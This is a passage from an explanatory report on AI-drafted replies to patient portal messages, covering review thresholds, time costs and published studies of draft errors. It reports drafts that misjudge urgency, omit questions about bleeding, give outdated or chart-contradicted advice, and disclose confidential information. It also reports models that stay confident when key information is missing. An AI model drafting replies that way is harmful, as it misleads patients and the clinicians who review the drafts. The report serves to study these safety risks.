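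A clinic should be wary of letting the threshold vary with the length of the queue. When the clinic was busy, the software would release drafts unread that a nurse would otherwise have checked, and that would be hard to explain to a patient harmed by one of them. It would be safer to keep the threshold fixed and use the length of the queue to decide when to call in another reviewer or stop offering AI drafts.

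Lykouris and Weng also point out that if people review only the items the software selects, it gets no data on its mistakes in the rest. They reserve a place in the queue for a post whose review would give the system new information. This idea is easier to apply in a clinic, which could get much of the same benefit by having someone read a small random sample of the drafts it would otherwise release or only glance at.

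### Why the model's own confidence is a weak guide

A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which drafts to hold for review. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on 500 medical questions, in some cases after adding wording that suggested uncertainty. It also tested a version with the correct option deleted, where the models should have recognized that they couldn't answer. Accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but confidence changed little in response to the missing information, and confident errors rose substantially.

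Exam questions differ from patient messages, but a portal model can have much the same problem. If it never receives the medication list, it lacks the fact that makes ibuprofen dangerous, and nothing in the message about the knee shows that this fact is missing. The psychiatric chatbots that under-triaged 23 emergencies were highly confident each time, so this weakness also occurs outside multiple-choice tests.

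Comparing several tools seems to work better. Basu and colleagues counted how many of their 13 tools flagged each message:

| Tools that flagged the message | Messages | Share that were hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 244 | 4% |
| 2 or 3 | 1,250 | 6% |
| 4 to 6 | 386 | 13% |
| 7 or more | 120 | 25% |

The count ranked the groups correctly, so a clinic could use it to decide which messages to read first. It was much less useful for deciding which to leave unread, because one in 25 messages in the lowest group still described a hazard. The count also measured danger in patients' messages rather than errors in the drafts. Agreement between tools might be a weaker sign of those errors if the tools all lack the same chart data.

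Another approach is to train separate software on the first model's past mistakes. Franc and colleagues did this for several kinds of prediction problem, and one of their two methods consistently beat common ways of scoring uncertainty. They didn't test it on drafted replies. A clinic could train such software on its record of which drafts clinicians corrected, but that record would mislabel some drafts. A draft would count as a mistake if a nurse only changed "Hello" to "Hi", and a dangerous draft would count as good if she sent it unchanged.

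Until someone tests these methods on real drafts, fixed rules are a sensible minimum. A clinic can require a close check whenever a draft names a drug or a dose, reassures the patient about a symptom, or comes from a model that didn't receive the medication list. The first rule would catch the ibuprofen, and the second the reassurance about iron.

### How hospitals choose in practice

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how data scientists at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto show the clinical team a table of possible thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the share of cases caught. The team then chooses a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can act on.

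In the hospital's hypothetical example, one threshold produces 72 alerts in ten months, of which 39 are correct, and misses 166 patients. A lower threshold produces 520 alerts, of which 162 are correct, and misses 43 patients. If every alert leads to a consultation with a scarce specialist, the team may prefer the higher threshold. If the patient's own doctors check each alert first, the team may be able to handle 520. The software then goes through a silent trial, in which it scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the results.

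A portal clinic could copy nearly all of this, except the hospital's option of picking the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reject this method because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important. If 2% of messages are urgent, the method treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, even though no clinician has chosen that ratio.

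Thresholds often start from nurses' experience. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes a system that alerts staff when patients report worrying symptoms after treatment. Working groups in each program debated the thresholds at length, relying on nurses who knew from years of phone calls which symptoms to expect on which day. After the launch, managers saw that many alerts were about normal pain on the day after surgery, so they stopped certain questions from triggering alerts in the first few days after surgery.

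Staffing often determines the threshold. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* gives figures for a check-up program in Akita, Japan, with 800 people, about 230 of whom have mild cognitive impairment. Catching 90% of them would take about 600 follow-up assessments and 200 staff hours. Most of the towns can manage only 300 to 350 assessments, which means missing about 40% of cases. This is acceptable, according to the paper, only if the program runs every year, so that a later round can find the people an earlier one missed. A patient whose bleeding ulcer is missed in message review gets a second chance only by writing again.

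*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes a similar choice in an emergency department. The team chose a threshold with few false alarms because staff were limited and might start to ignore frequent alerts. Simple rules, such as whether the patient had received an overdose antidote before arriving, then picked up some of the people the model missed. A clinic without enough staff for cut-off B could likewise combine A with a short list of rules, such as "dark stools and a blood thinner".

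Nurse protocols and excluded topics are also thresholds, although they aren't written as numbers. If a protocol requires staff to call any patient on warfarin who reports dark stools, someone has already decided that the risk is high enough to justify a call. Alan switches off its chatbot for psychological emergencies, which sets the threshold for those conversations at zero. There are few existing standards for ordinary portal messages. Gatto and colleagues know of no accepted standard for classifying medical urgency outside emergency medicine, so they had to write their own six levels.

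K Health and Hartford HealthCare, which run patient-facing systems, have published less about their thresholds than these hospitals have. A clinic buying such a product can't tell how many false alarms the vendor was willing to accept to avoid one missed emergency, but it can get a rough idea by asking the vendor to run the software at several cut-offs on a sample of the clinic's own labelled messages. The counts of flags and misses will show how many extra flags it takes to catch one more emergency, as they did for A and B.

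## What review costs in clinicians' time

In most clinics that have measured it, AI drafts have saved clinicians little or no time on each message. Clinicians who use a draft write less but have more to read. Published times for reading and answering one message range from about 1.5 to 5.5 minutes, so the two minutes per flag in our clinic's threshold calculation could be far too low. At 5.5 minutes per flagged message, a nurse would clear 11 an hour instead of 30, and even cut-off A would keep her busy almost 90% of the time.

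### How often clinicians use the drafts

A draft saves writing only if a clinician uses it, so the draft use rate limits what a clinic can gain. The rate was low in the first deployments. Stanford gave drafts to 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023, and Garcia and colleagues found that the average clinician used 20% of the drafts available when replying. That average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many replies they sent. If each reply counts equally instead, clinicians used about one draft in seven.

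In Colorado's nine clinics, staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%) between September 2023 and March 2024. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin, who used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. The team rewrote the prompt halfway through, and the share of drafts that physicians gave a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. Physicians still didn't use more of the drafts, perhaps because they had already formed an opinion of the tool. When 17 nurses joined and users got more training, the share of drafts used rose to 35.8%.

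The Wisconsin physicians also edited heavily. They sent 202 drafts with little or no change, which is 2.6% of all the drafts and 15% of the ones they used. They rewrote nearly half of the drafts they used so heavily that the researchers' software classed the result as a different text. A low rate of unedited drafts is mildly reassuring, since somebody must have looked at a text to change it, but a clinician can rewrite the greeting and still miss an error in the dose.

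Later studies report higher rates, partly because they count differently. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, by Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), 100 physicians at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but discarded nearly all of its text in more than half of those. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 clinicians and support staff at NYU Langone, whose use of drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a rate of 38% among 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties.

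| Deployment | Published rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 20% | Replies with a draft available, averaged across clinicians |
| Colorado, 2023–24 | 12% | All drafts the software wrote |
| Wisconsin physicians, 2023 | 17.5% | All drafts the software wrote |
| Wisconsin with nurses, 2023–24 | 35.8% | All drafts the software wrote |
| NYU Langone, 2023–24 | 19.4% | Cases in which a draft appeared |
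| Groningen, 2024 | 58% | Replies sent |
| Groningen, keeping more than a tenth of the text | 25% | Replies sent |

The Colorado and Wisconsin figures probably understate how often clinicians use a draft when they reply, because the software also writes drafts for messages that need no reply. At NYU Langone, 80% of messages got no reply.

Use of the drafts and their perceived benefit also vary with the kind of work. In Groningen, every specialty had the same prompts, but use ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses said the drafts helped them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that physicians receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model. Nine of the nurses also said they could handle more messages without forwarding them. If the nurses are right, some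 of the benefit goes to physicians who never see those messages, and timing each reply won't measure it.

### Less writing, more reading

The strongest early evidence comes from UC San Diego, the only one of these deployments that used random assignment. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 25 volunteer physicians received drafts immediately and another 27 received them three weeks later. The researchers also tracked 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. The changes in time were small in absolute terms. For example, physicians in the first group typically read for 26 seconds before they had drafts and 31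 seconds afterwards. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% saving, and the results make a saving that large in writing time unlikely.

Stanford compared the pilot with the five weeks before it. Clinicians took an average of 11.8 seconds longer per reply during the pilot, but their times varied so much that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 seconds faster to about 29 seconds slower. The pilot was also a weak test of the drafts themselves, because clinicians used them in only about 11% of all their replies. Even if each of those replies had taken 40 seconds less, the average would have changed by less than five seconds.

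Stanford's clinicians nevertheless reported that inbox work was less of a mental load, with the average score falling from 61 to 47 out of 100. Their work exhaustion also fell, from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. In another primary care deployment, described by Hu and colleagues, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought drafts could reduce their time in the inbox. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long.

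The Groningen study shows how clinicians spend the time. This table gives median times in seconds, so the first two columns don't add up exactly to the third.

| How the physician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, keeping more than a tenth of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, discarding nearly all of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |

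Physicians who kept the draft's text spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds reading. The 4-second difference in total time is well within what chance could produce. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34, so patients may have got more from about the same amount of physician time. Some drafts looked usable until the physician started editing. This happened more often (302 replies) than physicians keeping the draft's text (227), and these replies took longer than those started from a blank page.

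At NYU Langone, starting from a draft did save time. Clinicians and staff took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, a difference of 24 seconds or 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But they also spent time on drafts they didn't use. The researchers estimate that reading a draft as well as the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, so a draft would add 27 seconds to a message that takes 20 seconds to read (quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*).

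Suppose 100 messages arrive at such a clinic. About 20 get a reply, and if staff use a draft for a fifth of those, they save 24 seconds on each of four messages, or 96 seconds in total. The software also drafts replies to the other 96 messages, and if staff glance at each of those drafts for just one second, they lose the whole saving. The NYU researchers therefore suggest producing drafts only for messages likely to benefit, which seems the easiest improvement for most clinics.

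Participants in the 323-person pilot saved an average of 13 seconds per message. Support staff saved 23 seconds but clinicians saved only 3, a poor result for anyone who buys the software mainly to relieve physicians. The difference fits the pattern in Colorado, where the people who handled simpler messages liked the drafts more.

The totals from different hospitals aren't comparable, because each hospital measures time differently. Groningen excluded replies that took more than 10 minutes to start or more than 6 minutes to write, whereas Stanford kept readings of up to 50 minutes. The logs record only the time between clicks, so some of Stanford's readings presumably include a phone call or another patient.

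### Why replies got faster and the clinic got slower

A study published in *JAMA Network Open* in autumn 2026 covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, from March 2023 to May 2025. Columbia introduced Epic's drafting tool across the organization in December 2024. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, reports that turnaround was 8.6% longer with adoption of the tool, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used it to write a reply. These results seem to contradict each other, and readers could easily come away with only the second. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, puts the faster replies in the title and mentions the slower turnaround only in the summary.

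Both results can be true even if drafts save no time, as long as clinicians use them mostly for easy messages. Suppose a clinic gets 100 messages. Half are easy, such as a question about when to fast before a blood test, and get a reply in 6 hours. The other half are hard and get a reply in 10 hours. The clinic turns on drafts, and the extra reading makes every reply take 8.6% longer. Clinicians use drafts for 20 of the easy messages and none of the hard ones.

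| Messages | Wait before the tool | Wait after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy ones, answered from a draft | 6.0 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 30 easy ones, answered without | 6.0 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 50 hard ones, answered without | 10.0 hours | 10.9 hours |
| All 100 | 8.0 hours | 8.7 hours |

After the change, messages answered without a draft wait 9.2 hours on average, and those answered from a draft wait 6.5 hours, or 29% less. Comparing the two groups would give almost exactly Columbia's result, even though the tool in this example made every patient wait longer.

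The example shows only that such a pattern is possible. Columbia's drafts may have sped up some replies. Researchers can adjust for the length or category of a message, but not for whether the clinician knew the answer as soon as she read the question, because the log doesn't record that. The tool also may not have caused the 8.6% increase. Message volume was rising across the country in these years, and a busier inbox would also lengthen the wait.

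The same doubt applies to the 24-second figure from NYU Langone and to the Groningen table, since clinicians there also chose when to use a draft. UC San Diego largely avoided this problem by comparing all replies from physicians who had access to drafts, including replies written without one, with all replies from physicians who didn't have access. A clinic could run a better test by hiding the draft on a random half of its messages for a month.

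Turnaround normally measures the patient's wait rather than the clinician's workload. The Columbia study's closest measure of workload is the share of replies sent after hours, which rose with adoption by 0.61 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Replies that used a draft were 3.67 points less likely to go out after hours when patients asked about test results during the day, but 4.52 points more likely to when patients wrote outside working hours. Yesil's explanation is that doctors are tempted to answer from home when a draft is ready. It is equally possible that doctors who were already working in the evening used the draft because they were tired. The after-hours results also changed when the researchers defined working hours differently, so a clinic shouldn't rely on them much.

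### Which edits take the time

Some edits take much longer than others. Poursoltan and colleagues examined how physicians edited AI-drafted messages and how long the edits took, according to Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*. Messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because physicians made them so often.

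Suppose a physician spends 90 seconds correcting what a draft says about a blood result, four times a day, and 20 seconds correcting an appointment time, 30 times a day. The blood result corrections take 6 minutes a day and the appointment corrections take 10. The clinic should eliminate the appointment corrections, since the blood results are the work it pays a physician to do. Letting the software see the calendar, or sending messages about appointments to office staff, would save time without weakening the clinical check.

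In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) try to predict how much editing an AI draft will need. They compare the draft with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message, splitting the reply into sentences and using a language model to look for matching content in the draft. Matched content is text the clinician could have kept. Anything found only in the reply is an expected addition, and anything found only in the draft is an expected deletion.

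Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. Suppose the full draft had four sentences: sympathy, the remark about diet, advice to eat smaller meals and an offer of an appointment. Suppose the physician's reply had three: sympathy, the question about pregnancy and a request to answer today. Only the sympathy matches, so the clinician would have to delete three sentences and add two.

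The score, called edit-F1, combines these counts:

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Here it is 2 / (2 + 2 + 3), or about 0.29, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 29% reduction in editing compared with having no draft.

Their best models did slightly worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt describing what good replies contain, scored 0.26 on a set of partly synthetic messages, and the best small model trained on the hospital's conversations scored 0.25. When one clinician's reply served as the draft for another's, it scored 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they write that a colleague's good answer would need slightly more editing than the best models' drafts. Newer models may score higher, but a model without information about which clinician it is drafting for can't match everyone's habits.

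Some of the gap reflects clinical differences rather than taste. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while untrained models did so in only 2% of drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Before clinicians can use such a draft, they have to replace a confident explanation with a question. Training on examples with better questions raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%.

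The edit-load measure predicts the amount of editing, not the time it takes. It counts additions and deletions as equal work, although deleting a sentence about diet takes two seconds and recognizing that a reply should mention pregnancy takes medical knowledge. More importantly, the clinicians whose replies served as the standard never saw the drafts. A busy physician who had seen the draft might well have left the remark about diet in place. The measure estimates how much she would have to change to get the reply she would have written herself, but clinicians may accept drafts that differ from what they would have written.

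Dartmouth warns in its announcement that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them. This is plausible for long drafts, and Groningen's times also suggest it, but the Dartmouth team has not measured it yet. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The tested models are far from that level, with a best score of 0.26.

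### What careful reading does to the saving

Clinics usually argue that their AI drafts are safe because a clinician reads them before release, but the reason for buying the software is that it saves the clinician time. Both can hold if a draft saves more writing time than it adds in reading time, but the measured saving is so small that almost any real check uses it up.

To catch the mistake in the draft that blames the iron tablets, the nurse has to read the patient's whole message, read the draft, and open the medication list to look for warfarin. If opening and scanning the list takes 30 seconds, that step alone uses up more than the 24 seconds a draft saved at NYU Langone. She can keep the time saving only by skipping the list, and on most days skipping it will do no harm.

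Reading times at UC San Diego suggest that physicians have little time to spare for reviewing drafts. One draft published from that study is 103 words long, and patients' messages in one of Dartmouth's collections averaged 83 words. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need about 46 seconds to read both, before opening the chart. Physicians at UC San Diego typically started their reply after 31 seconds. They didn't necessarily skim, because many may have ignored the draft and written their own answer, and others may have read it more closely while editing. But drafts added only about five seconds to the typical reading time, enough to read about 20 words.

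Skimming also can't save much time. A doctor with 40 messages a day who uses a draft for a fifth of them, and saves 24 seconds on each, gains a little over three minutes. If she used a draft for all 40, she would gain 16 minutes, but looking at the chart for 30 seconds each time would take 20.

Lower mental load is the most consistent benefit in the surveys, but it is ambiguous for the same reason. Stanford's clinicians may have felt less tired because the draft spared them the effort of finding a kind way to begin, or because it spared them some thinking about the problem. The first would be a gain for everyone, but the second would make an omission, such as the missing question about bleeding, harder to notice. We can't distinguish these explanations using surveys of tiredness or logs of reply times.

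A manager who sees reply times fall by a third should find out why before treating the drop as a success. The drafts may have improved, or clinicians may be choosing them for easier messages. Clinicians may also have stopped opening the chart, which the health record's log can show. A target of 60 seconds per draft effectively limits how much checking clinicians can do, so a clinic should consider the error rate of its drafts when setting one.

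## The errors found in AI-drafted replies

A nurse often can't find the worst errors in an AI draft just by reading it, because they come from a question nobody asked or a fact that appears only in the chart. A draft that recommends a huge dose of a painkiller is also dangerous, but anyone with medical training can see that mistake when they read it.

### Sorting errors by how a reviewer can find them

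Researchers usually classify errors by topic. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 kinds of error in Stanford's drafts, grouped into five domains that include clinical reasoning and privacy. For someone running a queue, it is more useful to classify errors by what the reviewer has to do to spot them. The examples in this table are invented.

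| Error | What the reviewer must do | Example | How it could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement visible in the text | Read the draft attentively | The draft recommends two 500 mg acetaminophen tablets every hour for a cold. | Liver failure |
| Statement that only the chart contradicts | Open the chart | The draft recommends ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the patient takes warfarin. | Bleeding |
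| Outdated medical knowledge | Know that the advice has changed, or look it up | The draft suggests that a healthy 70-year-old start daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, which US guidance now discourages. | Bleeding |
| Missing question or warning | Work out what a good reply would contain | The draft explains that iron darkens the stools and doesn't ask about bleeding. | A bleeding ulcer goes untreated |
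| Wrong urgency | Judge the patient's message separately from the draft | A patient has a swollen, painful calf after a long flight, and the draft offers an appointment next week. | A blood clot reaches the lungs |

Any of the five kinds of error could cause serious harm, although most errors of each kind don't. A false statement can be as minor as a wrong clinic phone number. Overstating a message's urgency mostly wastes time. Medical Economics reports that when ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases, it recommended a physician visit where home care would have been enough. One draft can also contain several errors. The reply about iron omits a question and treats an urgent message as routine.

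An accurate draft reply is still an error if it reveals confidential information to the wrong person. Hu and colleagues describe a study of messages sent from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, some of them written by a parent or other proxy. GPT-4 recognized the proxy only 76% of the time, and its drafts disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. To catch these disclosures, the reviewer has to check who wrote the message as well as what the reply contains.

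At Stanford, a physician with access to the chart data checked 100 drafts and found at least one error in 57. Of those, 54 had errors in clinical reasoning and 16 had errors in communication. The researchers had deliberately included extra drafts that their error-checking software had flagged, so the error rate among ordinary drafts is probably lower. But the better version of that software flagged only 36 of the 100 drafts, so it missed at least 21 of the 57 in which the physician found errors.

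The same software then compared 132 drafts that clinicians had used with 1,438 that they hadn't. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one, so clinicians seem to avoid many of the bad drafts. Incomplete answers, wrong names and data from the wrong patient were all rarer in the used drafts, but missed escalations and missing advice about what to do if symptoms got worse were slightly more common. One would expect this if clinicians reject only the errors they can see. However, the differences were only about one percentage point or less, which is one or two errors in 132 drafts, and the software sometimes miscounts errors.

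### When the guideline has changed

Outdated advice is hard to spot because it used to be correct, and a reviewer who trained ten years ago may have learned it herself. One remedy is to give the model the current guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes to medical recommendations and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and text from the new guideline.

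GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognized 98.0% of the guideline changes, but only 77.9% of its answers applied the change in full. The others made errors such as leaving out a condition or applying the new rule to the wrong patients. Many of these errors were harmless, since 91.6% of the model's answers were clinically correct, but about one answer in 12 was clinically wrong even with the right guideline in the prompt.

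A small model, Qwen3-4B, did worst when new advice replaced old advice outright. It recognized 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied 41.1%. Telling it to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%.

The models in this test wrote recommendations, not letters to patients. A portal prompt like the one in Stanford's pilot contains the patient's message and some chart data, but no guideline unless someone adds one. Without it, the model has to rely on its training data, which may predate the guideline change.

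### The Boston oncology study

The best-known estimate of harm from unedited drafts comes from a study that a separate team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston ran in 2023. In *Effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms. An oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic, and GPT-4 drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, then edited drafts until they were fit to send.

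The physicians judged that a draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Two physicians rated each of 56 drafts and one physician rated each of the other 44, so the 11 ratings could refer to as few as six drafts or as many as 11. People often quote the percentages as shares of drafts, as in TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review*. TechTarget also reports that the physicians considered the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and in need of no editing in 58%.

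Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the case was. GPT-4 generally got the medical facts right. Its drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the physicians' own replies but were less likely to tell the patient to come in. A patient could learn about the side effects of radiotherapy from such a reply and still not realize that she should be in hospital.

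Physicians left much of this in place when they edited the drafts. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. In content, the edited replies resembled the drafts much more closely than the replies physicians had written unaided. Agreement between physicians on what a reply should contain rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The researchers see a possible benefit in this consistency, and patients might reasonably prefer advice that doesn't depend on which doctor opens the message. But two doctors who both keep the draft's advice will agree even if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that physicians were adopting the model's assessment rather than using the model to phrase their own. The task may explain part of the resemblance, because someone asked to make a draft acceptable has no reason to rewrite a sound paragraph.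 Testing whether reviewers notice dangerous drafts requires giving them drafts with errors inserted on purpose.

### What newer models get wrong

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the Boston study with its successors. The closest comparison, by Draelos and colleagues, tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 222 questions from patients. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that these models, which are also out of date, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of the questions.

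Tests of newer models mostly use harder questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers checked which actions 31 models recommended. The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Recommending nothing would have resulted in at least one such error in about 29% of cases.

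Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Typically, the model failed to recommend a test that it should have. The best models did better mainly because they left out fewer tests and follow-up visits, so omissions become rarer as models improve. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten general internists who worked without AI.

A later version of the test has 1,100 tasks and includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to Doximity, whose own product was among those tested. *No-Harm-Jury* reports potential severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, with omissions accounting for more than 80% of severe errors. The 24.6% is the highest rate among all the systems tested, so it doesn't show that the newest models are getting worse. These percentages also shouldn't be applied to a portal queue, because the test uses questions that doctors sent to specialists about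 cases they found difficult.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately, and all six models did worse on omissions. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for wrong advice, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09. Claude Opus also scored the answers, including its own, which is a reason for some caution. But the result fits a finding by Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth that untrained models rarely asked patients about their symptoms.

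Errors in judging urgency depend heavily on the choice of model. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* ranks 20 models on 900 invented patients. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, though the test couldn't reliably separate it from the next four. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored worse than escalating every patient would have. A clinic that buys a drafting tool should ask which model writes the drafts, because the vendor may use a cheaper one than its advertising suggests.

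### Ohio State's 201 drafts

These tests use questions that researchers or doctors have written or selected. Ohio State's primary care pilot used real patient messages, and its results are worse, partly because the drafts came from GPT-3.5. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two physicians used a standard framework for good communication with patients to assess 201 drafts from the end of the pilot, after the prompts had been improved several times. Nearly three quarters of the drafts fell short of the framework in some way.

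The physicians marked drafts as failing at gathering information in 52 of 139 general messages (37%). They used this mark when a draft asked a redundant or out-of-place question, such as one about a side issue instead of the main problem, so the figure is a poor measure of how often drafts left out a question they should have asked. In 42 of the general messages, the draft asked a useful question, and some drafts received both marks.

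Problems with the information itself were more common, affecting 56 general drafts (40%) and 33 of the 62 clerical ones (53%), which dealt with paperwork, medications and test results. Most of the affected drafts did not address what the patient wanted to know. One patient asked about donating a kidney and got information about donating blood. At least one physician marked the content as wrong in 21 drafts, about a tenth of the total.

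That tenth is probably an underestimate, because the physicians saw the patient's message and the draft but not the chart. They could spot false statements in the text, but a draft recommending ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin would have looked fine unless the patient had mentioned taking warfarin. Despite the faults, each physician would have used more than half of the general drafts, often after major edits. The physicians still in the pilot at the end voted unanimously against adopting the tool.

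### What the model never saw

The Ohio State pilot shows how limiting the data a model receives can produce a dangerous draft. For clerical messages, the model received the patient's medication list and about three months of test results. For general messages, it received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but no medication list. It did not receive the clinic notes for either type of message. The hospital restricted the data because of privacy concerns, the cost of sending more text to the model and limits on the period of data it could supply.

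If the man on warfarin were a patient there, his refill request would probably count as clerical, so the model would have information about the warfarin. His question about a sore knee would probably count as general, so the model would draft a reply without that information. A better model would lack the same information, although it might draft a question about blood thinners before naming a drug.

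Some of the information a good reply needs isn't in the chart either. At Ohio State, 21 of the 56 general drafts with information problems misstated how the clinic works. Stanford's physician also found many more such errors than the checking software did, and Chen and colleagues explain that some of these routines aren't written down. A nurse with a year's experience in the clinic knows, for example, that the lab closes at noon on Fridays. These mistakes rarely injure anyone, but correcting them takes up time that the reviewer could spend on the medication list.

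Giving the model more of the chart seems to help. A team at the Mayo Clinic built two drafting systems in which one model searches the hospital's records and the radiation oncology database for relevant facts, and a second model writes the reply. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared these systems with Epic's drafts on 51 messages. Six clinicians with access to the charts rated the replies without knowing which system had written them.

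| System | Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | Editing needed (1 to 4, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's drafts | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Mayo's system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Mayo's system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought that about 70% of the replies from Mayo's systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness. Some complained that Epic's drafts were reassuring but didn't answer the question. Better access to records is a likely reason for the gap, but the systems also used different models and instructions, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

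### Why a good average can hide a dangerous draft

Even the highest-rated system at Mayo made errors that a patient could have acted on. One Gemini reply mentioned a medication that wasn't in the patient's chart. Another needlessly told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer. In one case, all three systems recommended repeating the PSA test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. The advice sounds routine, and a reviewer would have to know his treatment history to object. The error also shows that a model with access to a patient's record may not use it properly.

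Cao and colleagues learned of these errors from the clinicians' comments and did not count errors systematically, so nobody can say whether Mayo's systems make fewer dangerous mistakes than Epic's. The ratings can't show this either, because a few dangerous drafts would lower the average too little for a clinic to notice. If a system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 990 are rated 4.4 out of 5 and ten are dangerous and rated 1, the average is 4.37. Without the dangerous drafts, it would be 4.40.

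Averaging scores for different qualities makes this worse. To choose models, the Mayo team averaged scores for correctness, completeness, clarity and empathy. A reply that scored 1 for correctness and 5 for everything else would average 4. The six clinicians also agreed much less about correctness than about empathy, so the most important score was among the least reliable.

Easy messages can raise the average too. In a study of vein disease questions that Hu and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 answered all 20 simple questions appropriately and completely, but only 15 of the 20 complex ones. At those rates, if nine in ten messages at a clinic were simple, the overall success rate would be 97.5%, even though a quarter of the replies to complex messages fell short.

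This helps explain a pattern in the wider research. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, in which raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' replies or better. Yet in live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. A rater can see at once that a reply is clear and kind, but may not notice that it should have asked about bleeding, and so may give it full marks.

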